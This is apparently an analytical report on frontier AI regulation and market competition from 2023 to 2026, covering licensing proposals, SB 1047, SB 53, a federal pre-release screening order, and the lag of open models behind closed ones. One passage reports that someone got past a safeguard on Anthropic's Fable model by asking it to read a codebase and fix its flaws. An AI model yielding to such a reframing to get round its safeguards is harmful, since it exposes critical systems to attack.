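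Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework in September 2023 that would have created an independent body to license sophisticated general-purpose models, like GPT-4, and AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Companies would have had to test their models before deployment, manage risks and report incidents. To guard against capture, the senators proposed strong conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff. But the investors' fears were reasonable for this proposal, because it had no compute or spending threshold and a start-up selling facial recognition might have needed a licence.

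In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a narrower licensing proposal. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or intended for fields such as bioengineering and cybersecurity. It addressed only biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. Developers would have needed a licence before releasing a model. The licence could vary with the risk, so a low-risk model might be published with open weights, while a riskier one might go only to vetted customers. Few start-ups would have trained models near the threshold, but a new frontier developer would have needed approval for its first product.

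Congress passed none of these proposals, but they show that licensing was a real possibility in 2024 and not the critics' invention. SB 1047 was a different proposal, however, so an argument against the senators' frameworks did not automatically apply to it.

### The arguments for and against prior approval

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons for acting before a model is released. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly during development. Safeguards often fail once many people can use a model. Abilities can also spread quickly, especially if someone publishes or steals the weights, and a later penalty cannot undo any of these problems.

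Anderljung and colleagues first proposed safety standards and registration, and treated licensing as one way to enforce the standards for the riskiest models. They acknowledged that licences could reduce competition and invite regulatory capture. Some of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, companies likely to hold such licences. That is a reason for caution, but it does not refute their argument.

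The danger became less hypothetical in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had advanced hacking abilities. On 11 May, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a non-profit that supports stronger AI rules, praised the Trump administration's reported plan to screen frontier models before release. It argued that oversight led by developers no longer matched what the models could do.

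The American Enterprise Institute's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* made the competition case against such screening. It argued that standards should come from practitioners and improve with experience, because a government licence would be more likely to become a "competitive moat that protects incumbents". Licence standards can favour the methods that existing companies use. If an agency accepts only the tests that three large labs designed, a newcomer with a cheaper way to make a model safe has to persuade the agency to accept its method before it can sell anything.

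But practitioners' standards can have the same bias, since most practitioners work for the large labs. Waiting for experience is also a poor way to handle a danger that might kill many people the first time it appears. The case for prior approval is therefore strongest for a few models with a demonstrated, severe danger, and weakest for models that a law covers only because they are large.

### The auditor's certificate in SB 1047

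SB 1047 came closest to licensing in June 2024. The bill had asked the Frontier Model Division to set up an "optional" accreditation process for auditors. Amendments from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection kept the accreditation but made the audits compulsory. From 2028, a developer would have needed an accredited auditor's certificate before using a covered model or making it available. A slow audit could therefore have delayed the company's own use of the model as well as sales.

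The committee denied that this was licensing, and it was right in the sense that no state official would have issued the certificate. A developer that disagreed with one auditor could also have tried another, which it could not do with a single licensing agency. But the Division would have decided who could be an auditor. If it had accredited only two or three firms, a newcomer could have waited as long for an audit as for a licence.

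Incumbents would have had some influence over the auditors. The committee put the Division under a five-member board with one seat for the AI industry and one for the open-source community. One seat would not have given the industry control, and the open-source seat gave some protection to developers outside the big companies. The auditors' need for repeat business might have given incumbents more influence than the board seat did, because almost all the auditors' clients would have been very large developers.

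The final text dropped the certificate. From 2026 a developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report, but it would not have needed to pass the audit before releasing a model. The bill still banned releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the developer would have judged that risk itself and answered to the Attorney General for its judgement afterwards.

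The comparison with licensing was therefore partly valid in June but much weaker by the time Newsom vetoed the bill. The change also meant that a newcomer would have faced less risk of a delayed launch but more risk in court afterwards. It would have had no certificate to show its investors or a judge.

### The federal arrangement of 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed executive order 14409, published in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Biden's order had required developers to file reports. Trump's set up a voluntary process through which the government can examine a model before release:

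1. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. It can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, and the partners get early access so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

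The order does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the order nevertheless creates a government test that can detect when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, which a mandatory regime would need.

A rejected draft from May would have given the government 90 days for its review, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). If a lab finished a new model every three months, a 90-day review would mean its newest model was almost always under review. Ordinary customers may wait longer than even the 30 days, because that period ends when the trusted partners get the model.

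Ten days after the order, on 12 June, the government acted outside the voluntary process. The Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the sharing of sensitive technology with foreigners, to bar every foreign national from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that Anthropic had launched Fable 5 three days earlier. The ban applied even to foreign nationals inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for all customers until 1 July.

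In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had bypassed one of Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It argued that other public models could find the same flaws, and that applying this standard to everyone would essentially stop new releases across the industry. This account comes from the company with the most to lose, and the government did not publish its own evidence.

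Next, on 26 June 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news" and said that OpenAI had planned an open launch. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad release. OpenAI did not want this way of controlling access to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Three years earlier, Altman had asked the Senate for an agency that could refuse permission, but he had wanted a public licence with known standards rather than a private request from the government.

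### Whether the arrangement amounts to licensing

Adam Conner called the result a "de facto" licensing system in Lawfare in October 2026. Conner wrote that basic matters were still unclear because the government had not published the framework, including who had access to it and whether developers could share their models with other governments. In an earlier article for the Center for American Progress, Conner conceded that no single step had created a licensing regime, but argued that the steps together had the same effect because the treatment of Anthropic showed other companies what might happen if they refused a request.

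Commentators with different politics agreed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the arrangement a de facto involuntary licensing or preapproval regime. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute thought the administration was heading toward a policy "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's.

The comparison is weaker legally. Just Security noted that the order cites no statute that would allow compulsory permits, and expected courts to block any attempt to require them. A writer for the Harvard Law Review found export-control rules a strained fit for the action against Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* says there is no known earlier use of these powers of that kind. But a developer whose model is off the market may not want to spend months in court, because it can usually resume sales sooner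 by cooperating.

The federal arrangement therefore gives officials much of a licensing agency's power without the stated standard, set procedure and right of appeal that make a typical licensing system predictable. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised "an arbitrary, post-hoc system", and Axios' *AI+ Government* described case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

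Case-by-case power also lets officials favour one competitor over another. The administration had been fighting Anthropic since February over military use of its models, and the Center for American Progress worried that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a rival release its own. The Center had no evidence that this had happened, and accepted that the action over Mythos might have been legitimate. But without published reasons, neither Anthropic nor its rivals could tell whether a decision was made for security or political reasons.

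### Who bore the delay

The known delays affected two of the largest developers. Anthropic lost its two most advanced models for 19 days, and OpenAI waited about 12 days between its limited launch and the reported approval. Both could keep selling older models, such as Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which a newcomer with a single model could not have done.

Their customers bore some of the harm too. In 2024 a16z had warned that start-ups could suddenly lose a model they had built on if California's Attorney General ordered a shutdown. Something very similar happened in 2026, but the order came from the federal government and had nothing to do with a state safety law. A recall can hurt these companies more than a slow licence would. A start-up waiting for a late model can keep using the old one, but if the government withdraws a model after release, the start-up has to repair a product that its customers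 are already using.

Limited releases can also give some customers an advantage over others. Suppose a large security company is a trusted partner and gets a new model a month before a start-up that sells a competing service. The large company can use that month to improve its product. Early access serves the order's purpose, because partners who run or protect critical systems can use the time to fix flaws before criminals find them. But to avoid favouring large security firms, the government would have to admit their smaller rivals as partners too.

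Besides taking time, reviews may limit developers' use of their own models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites reports suggesting that a submitted model would stay in a high-security environment during the review and that the developer's employees would have limited access to it. A lab that uses its newest model to write code would lose that help for up to a month. However, officials wanted models that were almost ready for launch instead of early versions, which spares developers repeated reviews.

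### Smaller developers and the unpublished rules

The federal arrangement has mostly left smaller developers out of both the reviews and the talks. The administration finished its framework by 1 August and showed it to selected companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among those at a White House meeting on 4 August. Semafor reported that officials generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from the conversations. The framework was still secret on 6 October, when Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, described another push for answers.

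A company that is trying to catch up can benefit from being outside the framework. The review reportedly covers only state-of-the-art closed models, so a developer six months behind the leaders could launch while they waited for review. It would lose that advantage once its own closed model reached the frontier, just when it began to compete with the leaders directly.

Some open-model developers fear the opposite effect. They told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that the government had examined and approved. Buyers might treat a federal review as a mark of quality even though it was meant only to look for hacking abilities. Open-model developers did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily, so they may have had no way to get the same review.

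On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, including Public Citizen and the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to publish the framework. They warned that sharing it only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models. Stan (2026) took up the same argument in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

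The groups did not name a small developer that had lost a sale or delayed a launch, but the mechanism is plausible. Unlike a closed start-up approaching the frontier, OpenAI has seen the rules and can plan its tests and launch dates around them. Nobody outside the talks knows how the government defines "state-of-the-art". Part of the test may have to stay classified, since publishing it could show attackers which abilities to look for or help developers train for the test. Keeping that part secret does not justify hiding the deadlines, the list of deciding officials or the way to challenge a decision, which a newcomer most needs to know.

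### Proposals for a statutory process

Both developers that the government delayed still supported oversight. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* calls for independent oversight that avoids needless barriers for start-ups and does not lock "today's industry structure into law". Large labs might still benefit from such a law, but published rules would at least reach their smaller rivals at the same time.

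In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposed combining audits with disclosure. The government would examine each covered developer from the start, testing its models and inspecting its safety practices. Accredited private verifiers might later share the work, but only the government could impose binding consequences. Developers would also submit confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated AI research. When DiMolfetta (2026) covered the disclosure plan in October, a task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers. A separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, would move oversight from national security officials to a civilian-led framework.

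For a newcomer, much would depend on whether a slow examiner could hold up a release indefinitely. Under US merger law, companies that notify the government of a large merger generally wait 30 days and can then go ahead unless the agencies ask for more information or sue. An AI law could likewise let a developer release its model after a fixed period unless the government gave written reasons to stop it. This would shorten the wait that makes licensing so hard on small developers, but it would also let a dangerous model through if the examiners ran out of time.

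## How California traded safety duties against competition concerns

In August 2024 California's legislators had to decide how much safety to give up to reassure AI developers. Senator Wiener amended SB 1047 heavily on 15 August, and most of his changes lowered developers' costs or legal risks by removing some protection for the public. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill six weeks later, but not because he feared it would concentrate the market. The laws that California and New York passed afterwards require less of developers and do more to spare small ones.

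### The August 2024 amendments

The bill's 3 July text, which followed changes by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would have created a Frontier Model Division to review developers' yearly certifications, publish anonymised incident reports and advise the Attorney General on possible violations. The Division could also have charged developers fees to cover its costs. Calvin wrote that Wiener removed the Division because stakeholders worried about "excessive institutional overhead". The version the California Legislature passed made an existing agency responsible for the compute thresholds, safety guidance and audit rules, and contained no fees. The lack of fees would have helped newcomers most, since a flat fee takes a larger share of a small developer's budget.

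In exchange, the state lost the specialists who would have read the filings. Developers would have sent redacted safety protocols and audit reports to the Attorney General, who could have asked for the full versions. But a lawyer in that office might not have noticed that a lab had done a poor job of testing its model for biological risks. The state also lost the Division's advisory committee on open-source AI, although open-source developers kept a seat on the Board of Frontier Models.

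Wiener enlarged that board from five members to nine and added experts on weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety. The final text also barred members from having a financial interest in any company the board regulated, so an executive with shares in a covered lab could not have taken the industry seat. This made regulatory capture less likely than under the July text.

The yearly certification under penalty of perjury became a signed statement with no new criminal liability. This answered the complaint that start-ups would need expensive lawyers before an officer would sign. The new statements would not have had the same legal weight, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. Executives also lost a personal reason not to lie, the risk of prison for perjury, which a civil penalty on the company would not replace. The loss was probably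 small, since existing law on filing false documents with a public agency still applied.

Replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" addressed the investors' complaint that nobody knew how much assurance was enough. Courts already use reasonable care in negligence cases, where they ask what a reasonable person would have done in the same situation. The older standard required a developer's protocol to give assurance that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk. A developer that ran sensible tests and still missed a danger would have had a better defence under the new standard.

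The final bill listed what courts should consider:

- the quality of the developer's safety protocol;
- how faithfully the developer followed it;
- how it compared with the protocols of developers with similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks.

The comparison with other developers could have hurt newcomers, because a lab with hundreds of safety staff might set a standard that a company of 80 people could not match. It could also have weakened safety, because if every leading lab had cut its testing, each could have defended itself by pointing to the others.

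The new limit on civil penalties gave up the most protection. Under the July text, any violation from 2026 on could have brought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. The final bill allowed that penalty only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that spent $200 million on computing power and never wrote a safety protocol would have risked a $20 million penalty under the July text, but no such penalty under the final text until its model did harm or was about to. The change meant small developers no longer had to fear a huge fine for faulty paperwork, but it also gave careless developers less reason to do the paperwork.

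Anthropic had asked for something like this in a July letter. According to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), the company wanted the bill to hold developers responsible for catastrophes instead of enforcing rules before any harm. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* reported that the Attorney General could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. This overstates the change, because the final text still let the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction, and even dropped the July condition that the model must have caused harm or posed an imminent risk. Calvin described the ordinary legal test for an injunction as "high but reachable".

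Other amendments strengthened the bill. Outside audits would have started in 2026 instead of 2028, and developers would have had to publish redacted protocols and audit reports, so newcomers could have learned from the leading labs' methods. The final text also exempted the Attorney General's copies from public records requests, which addressed a16z's fear that competitors would obtain them.

One change directly helped small firms. The July text required a developer's contractors to run their own channels for anonymous complaints and keep the records for seven years, so a five-person company hired to test a model would have needed its own channel. The final bill let contractors' employees use the developer's channel instead. Both versions also voided any contract that shifted a developer's liability under the bill onto its customers.

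Most of the concessions went to companies large enough to fall under the bill. Start-ups were already exempt from nearly all of it and gained mainly from the contractor rule and the new $10 million floor for fine-tuning. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI said the amendments appeased "a couple of leading AI companies" and did little for universities and open-source developers. He was largely right about who benefited, although the floor protected people who fine-tune open models.

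Many opponents still objected to the bill after it was amended. Eight California members of Congress wrote to Newsom on the day of the changes, asking him to veto it. The newsletter From the New World called the changes "basic and insufficient" and complained that Wiener should have made them in April.

### The uniform pricing rule

To address market power, the July text also required sellers of access to covered models and operators of large computing clusters to publish uniform prices for "a given level of quality and quantity" and avoid unlawful discrimination.

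The rule addressed the worry that a cloud provider would favor its AI partner over other developers. Under the rule, a provider that charged its partner $1.50 per chip-hour and a rival start-up $2.50 for the same service in the same quantity would have had to publish one price for both. But prices could still have varied with quantity, so a start-up that rented 500 chips would have gained little from seeing the price for 50,000.

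The rule might have hurt some start-ups. It allowed cluster operators to offer free or discounted computing to public bodies, universities and non-commercial researchers, but it did not mention start-ups. A provider that gave start-ups $100,000 of free computing, or cut its price to win a promising one, might have broken the law.

Published prices can also weaken competition when there are only a few sellers. If Amazon, Microsoft and Google can see one another's prices, each expects the others to match a price cut, so none has much to gain from making one.

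Enforcement would also have been awkward. The Attorney General could have sought damages and penalties, but courts could have issued injunctions only over models that had caused harm or posed an imminent risk. The bill apparently gave them no way to order a cloud provider to serve a start-up on fair terms.

Wiener dropped the whole rule in August. Calvin wrote that start-ups and larger companies had warned of unintended consequences, but did not list them. Start-ups may have feared losing their discounts, and large companies had an obvious interest in keeping their prices private. Wiener could have permitted discounts for start-ups or kept only the ban on discrimination. Removing the rule did not reduce safety, but it left the bill with no rule on how powerful suppliers treated smaller rivals.

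### CalCompute

CalCompute, the public computing cluster, remained in the bill after the amendments but had no funding. In his June statement to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Wiener had promised access for "startups, researchers, and community groups". By August the plan was to place the cluster within the University of California if possible, and Calvin described its purpose as supporting open-source and academic research. The final bill still mentioned start-ups in its opening findings, but not in the section that set up CalCompute.

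That section provided for a 14-member consortium of people from universities, labour organisations, public-interest groups, technical fields and state agencies, with no seat reserved for a start-up. The consortium had to produce only a plan, with a cost estimate and advice on who could use the machines. It could not begin this work until the legislature funded it in a later budget.

CalCompute's potential to help competition depended on its size. NTIA's estimate for Meta's chips implies a price of about $20,000 each, so a cluster of 1,000 chips would cost roughly $20 million before buildings and electricity. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the cluster would take almost eight years to reach 10^26 operations. It could perform 10^23 in three days, which is plenty for fine-tuning an open model or running many safety tests. Completing a 10^26 run in about four months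 would require 25,000 chips, costing about $500 million. A cluster costing tens of millions of dollars could have helped firms that adapt models, if the consortium had given them access, but it would not have created a new frontier developer.

### Newsom's veto message

Newsom (2024) did not mention market concentration, start-ups or open-source models in his veto message. He came closest when he raised a concern about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". His main objection was that SB 1047 defined its scope by size. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might become "equally or even more dangerous", and that a law that ignored them could give the public a false sense of security.

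Newsom also complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not people used it in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. This was only partly fair. The duties applied whatever the model's use, but they concerned mass casualties and similar disasters, and a company that built a recipe app on a covered model had no duties as a developer.

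A law that followed Newsom's reasoning could apply to many start-ups that SB 1047 did not cover. If it covered every model that might help someone make a weapon, it would apply to a ten-person company that trained a biology model for $2 million. The tests and security measures that SB 1047 required of large labs might cost that company more than the training did. If the law covered risky uses instead, it would apply to start-ups that sell AI to hospitals, banks and employers.

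Lawmakers can apply a rule to more companies without overburdening small ones, but only if the duties are light. Executive order 14110 set a threshold of just 10^23 operations for biological models, which a company could cross for about $139,000 at $2 per chip-hour. The order required only reports from such a company. SB 1047's safety protocol, annual audit and shutdown capability would have been far too expensive for a developer of that size.

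Partly to reassure small developers, Wiener had replaced the March version's clause on equally capable models with the $100 million test, which made the bill depend more on size. The change addressed the start-ups' complaint but made the bill more vulnerable to Newsom's objection. Even the March version would probably have missed a small biology model, because it compared models by their general capabilities.

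Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and he thought the state might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. But he wanted a law based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. After the veto he convened a group of experts to work out an approach.

### The expert report and SB 53

The final report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, published in June 2025, warned that competitive pressure was undermining safety and that policymakers had to prevent a race to the bottom, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. The investors had instead feared that safety rules would leave too little competition. Both concerns can be valid, since strong rivals may push a lab to lower its prices but also to do less testing.

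Wiener's next bill, SB 53, aimed to put the group's recommendations into law. An analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it as much narrower than SB 1047, with a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025).

The statute's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets duties according to both training compute and revenue:

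| Developer | Main duties | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Has trained no model above 10^26 operations | None | None |
| Has trained one, with annual revenue of $500 million or less | Publish basic facts about each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger; make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk; protect safety staff who report dangers | None |
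| Has trained one, with annual revenue above $500 million | All of the above; publish and follow a safety framework; summarise risk assessments for each new model; report regularly to the state on risks from internal use; give safety staff an anonymous channel | $1 million per violation |

The civil penalties apply only to the largest developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to publish its report breaks the law but faces no fine under the statute. An employee could still sue the company for retaliation. The penalties are modest even for large developers. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and 0.01 percent for one that takes in $10 billion.

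SB 53 has no ban on releasing a dangerous model, no compulsory outside audit and no shutdown requirement. Cloud providers do not have to check their customers. A large developer must follow its own safety framework, but the developer decides how strict that framework is. This gives it a reason to promise little, since demanding promises are easier to break than vague ones.

The law is clearer than SB 1047 about start-ups that fine-tune other companies' models. It defines a frontier developer as a company that has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 computing operations. A company that downloads a frontier model and trains it a little further has no duties under the law, so legislators didn't need a separate spending threshold to protect it.

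The legislature addressed Newsom's objection in SB 53's findings. It wanted to follow the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It accepted that models from those companies might one day pose catastrophic risks, but left that problem for later, writing that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". SB 53 depends on company size even more than SB 1047 did, because it uses revenue as well as compute, and the ten-person biology company is still exempt.

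The Department of Technology can recommend covering other models in its yearly review of the definitions, first due by January 2027, but only the legislature can change the law. An annual review may be too slow if a small company trains a dangerous model in the meantime.

SB 53 also revived CalCompute in nearly the same form. A 14-member consortium is to deliver a plan by January 2027, but again only if the legislature provides the money. The law has no pricing rule and does not repeat SB 1047's ban on passing liability to customers.

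### New York's RAISE Act

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted that New York's legislature had approved the RAISE Act before SB 53 became law, and that the governor was still considering it in October 2025. The act became law that December. Amendments in 2026 brought its duties for each size of developer close to SB 53's.

New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California normally gives them 15 days. The shorter deadline helps the state respond, but it is harder to meet for a small developer with nobody on call at weekends. New York's fee-funded enforcement office resembles the Frontier Model Division that California dropped in 2024. Start-ups that do not train frontier models will not pay those fees, so a state can fund a specialised regulator without charging most small firms.

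The final RAISE Act also does not address Newsom's objection, because it does not cover small models that fall below its compute thresholds, however dangerous they may be.

### Investors, labs and attempts to override state laws

Anthropic was the first major AI developer to endorse SB 53. Andreessen Horowitz had meanwhile moved closer to the substance of such a law. Its federal roadmap includes a short public disclosure similar to the report that SB 53 requires from every frontier developer, but the firm wanted Congress to take the lead. By then, much of the disagreement was about whether states should make these rules at all.

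Congress twice declined to override state AI laws in 2025. Senators voted 99 to 1 to remove such a provision from the summer budget bill, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025). In December, House leaders left another out of the annual defence bill, despite lobbying by what Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) called a "powerful coalition of tech companies".

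President Trump then tried to achieve some of this without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts the main steps:

- Executive order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also denied some broadband funding to states with "onerous" AI laws.
- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
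- In July the FTC sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law could override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The privacy group EPIC replied that the agency had no power to do this.

None of these steps is a statute, so their legal force is doubtful, but they may still influence legislators. Colorado replaced its AI law with a milder one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department.

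The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July 2026 with Democratic support. It grew out of the broader Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). An earlier draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The July bill bases developers' duties on their size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It would stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

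Those are the main subjects of the state frontier laws, which already exclude most start-ups. The bill would still let states regulate companies that use AI, and those rules are more likely to affect a start-up that sells software to hospitals or employers. Large labs would therefore get most of the relief from conflicting state rules.

No federal statute had overridden the state frontier laws by early December 2026. In mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats will control both chambers from January (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), and they may write a different bill.

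On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which a federal law would replace weaker state rules but leave more protective ones in place. A new frontier developer would know the minimum it had to meet everywhere, but would still need lawyers to check which states required more.

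## Whether start-ups and open models kept pressure on the leading firms

Between 2024 and December 2026, open models helped make capable AI much cheaper. But only a few developers stayed at the frontier, and three of them took a growing share of business spending on AI. Lina Khan was broadly right to expect that open weights would help firms that use models, and Cottier and colleagues were broadly right to expect that costs would confine frontier training to a handful of organisations.

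Five measures help to test the 2024 predictions, and each can mislead on its own:

- The number of developers near the frontier shows how much choice a customer has for the hardest tasks.
- The lag of open models is the time since a closed model first did as well as the best open model does now.
- The price for equal capability shows whether rivals force each other to charge less. Price per token is a poor substitute, because a model that charges half as much per token but uses three times as many costs 50 percent more for the job.
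- Market shares show what customers chose, but shares of spending and shares of use can differ widely.
- New entry counts only if the newcomer gets close to the leaders and remains independent.

### How close the followers came

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. In late May 2026 OpenAI's best model scored 159 on it, Google's 157, Anthropic's 156 and Meta's 155. The margins of error are several points wide, so the order of these four is uncertain. The best open-weight model, Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 152.

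Epoch AI's comparison of the United States and China found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States and that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a popular text ranking and cost 40 percent less. But Anthropic had already released a stronger model, Fable 5, and Kimi K3 did much worse than the leading US models in government tests of hacking ability, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

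Estimates of how far open models lag depend heavily on the tests used. Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks, which makes it look better than it is. DeepSeek's own results put its V4 Pro model level with US models about two months old. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) included private tests and found V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old. *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 benchmarks, also found a much longer lag on private tests than on public ones.

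CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers another leading Chinese model. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) has the newest figures. It uses a different index and counts the days since a public closed model first reached the same score.

| Source | Open models compared | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Average, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
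| Epoch AI | Average, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Best models of early 2026, public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Best models of early 2026, private tests | 8–10 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking ability, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
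| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, the best US open model, same day | 177 days |

The lag depends partly on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day each day after that. All these comparisons exclude the leading labs' unreleased models, so the lag behind the best private models is probably longer.

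It isn't clear whether open models' lag is growing. *How far behind are open models?* found that the lag was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown since. But on Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind at release, and Kimi K3 (95 days) and K3.1 Pro both had shorter lags.

Customers may care more about whether an older level of ability is good enough. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claimed that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. "Nobody" is surely too strong, but customers can accept a three-month lag more easily once the older model can do the job.

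### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's releases around the start of 2025 were the best evidence that a company with modest resources could come close to the leaders. In its technical report on V3, the model on which it built R1, DeepSeek calculated a training cost of $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

The figure covered only the official training of V3. DeepSeek said the figure left out earlier research and experiments, and it also excluded salaries, chip purchases and the later training that turned V3 into R1. The closest comparison is GPT-4's final training run, which OpenAI had completed more than two years earlier and which Cottier and colleagues estimated cost $40 million. DeepSeek's run still cost only about one-seventh as much.

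A newcomer would have to pay for experiments too. AI companies, including smaller Chinese ones such as MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), spend most of their computing power on experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, compared with a speculative 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's comparable o1 model, but thought many claims about R1's low cost were overstated.

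R1 used about 4 percent of SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that later open models, such as GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5, used between 4 and 6 percent. SB 1047 would therefore not have covered the models that put the most pressure on US labs in 2025 and early 2026. Moonshot has since published larger models, which may come closer to the threshold.

### Prices

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measures the cost of running a model through a whole benchmark, which accounts for how many tokens each model used. It finds that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of five to ten a year from April 2024 to November 2025. Epoch AI had earlier found declines by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, but it used prices per token.

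Over the same period, the cost of running the newest frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because they were bigger and produced longer chains of reasoning. If the best model costs $10 to run on a benchmark, a year later another model can match its score for $1 or $2, but the new best model costs $30 to $180 to run. A start-up's costs therefore fall sharply if last year's ability is enough, but rise if it always needs the best model.

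Competition explains only part of the fall in prices. Anyone can host an open model, so its price should stay near the cost of running it. Gundlach and colleagues therefore attributed any faster fall in closed models' prices than in open models' prices to competition. This effect was smaller than that of better algorithms, which cut prices about threefold a year.

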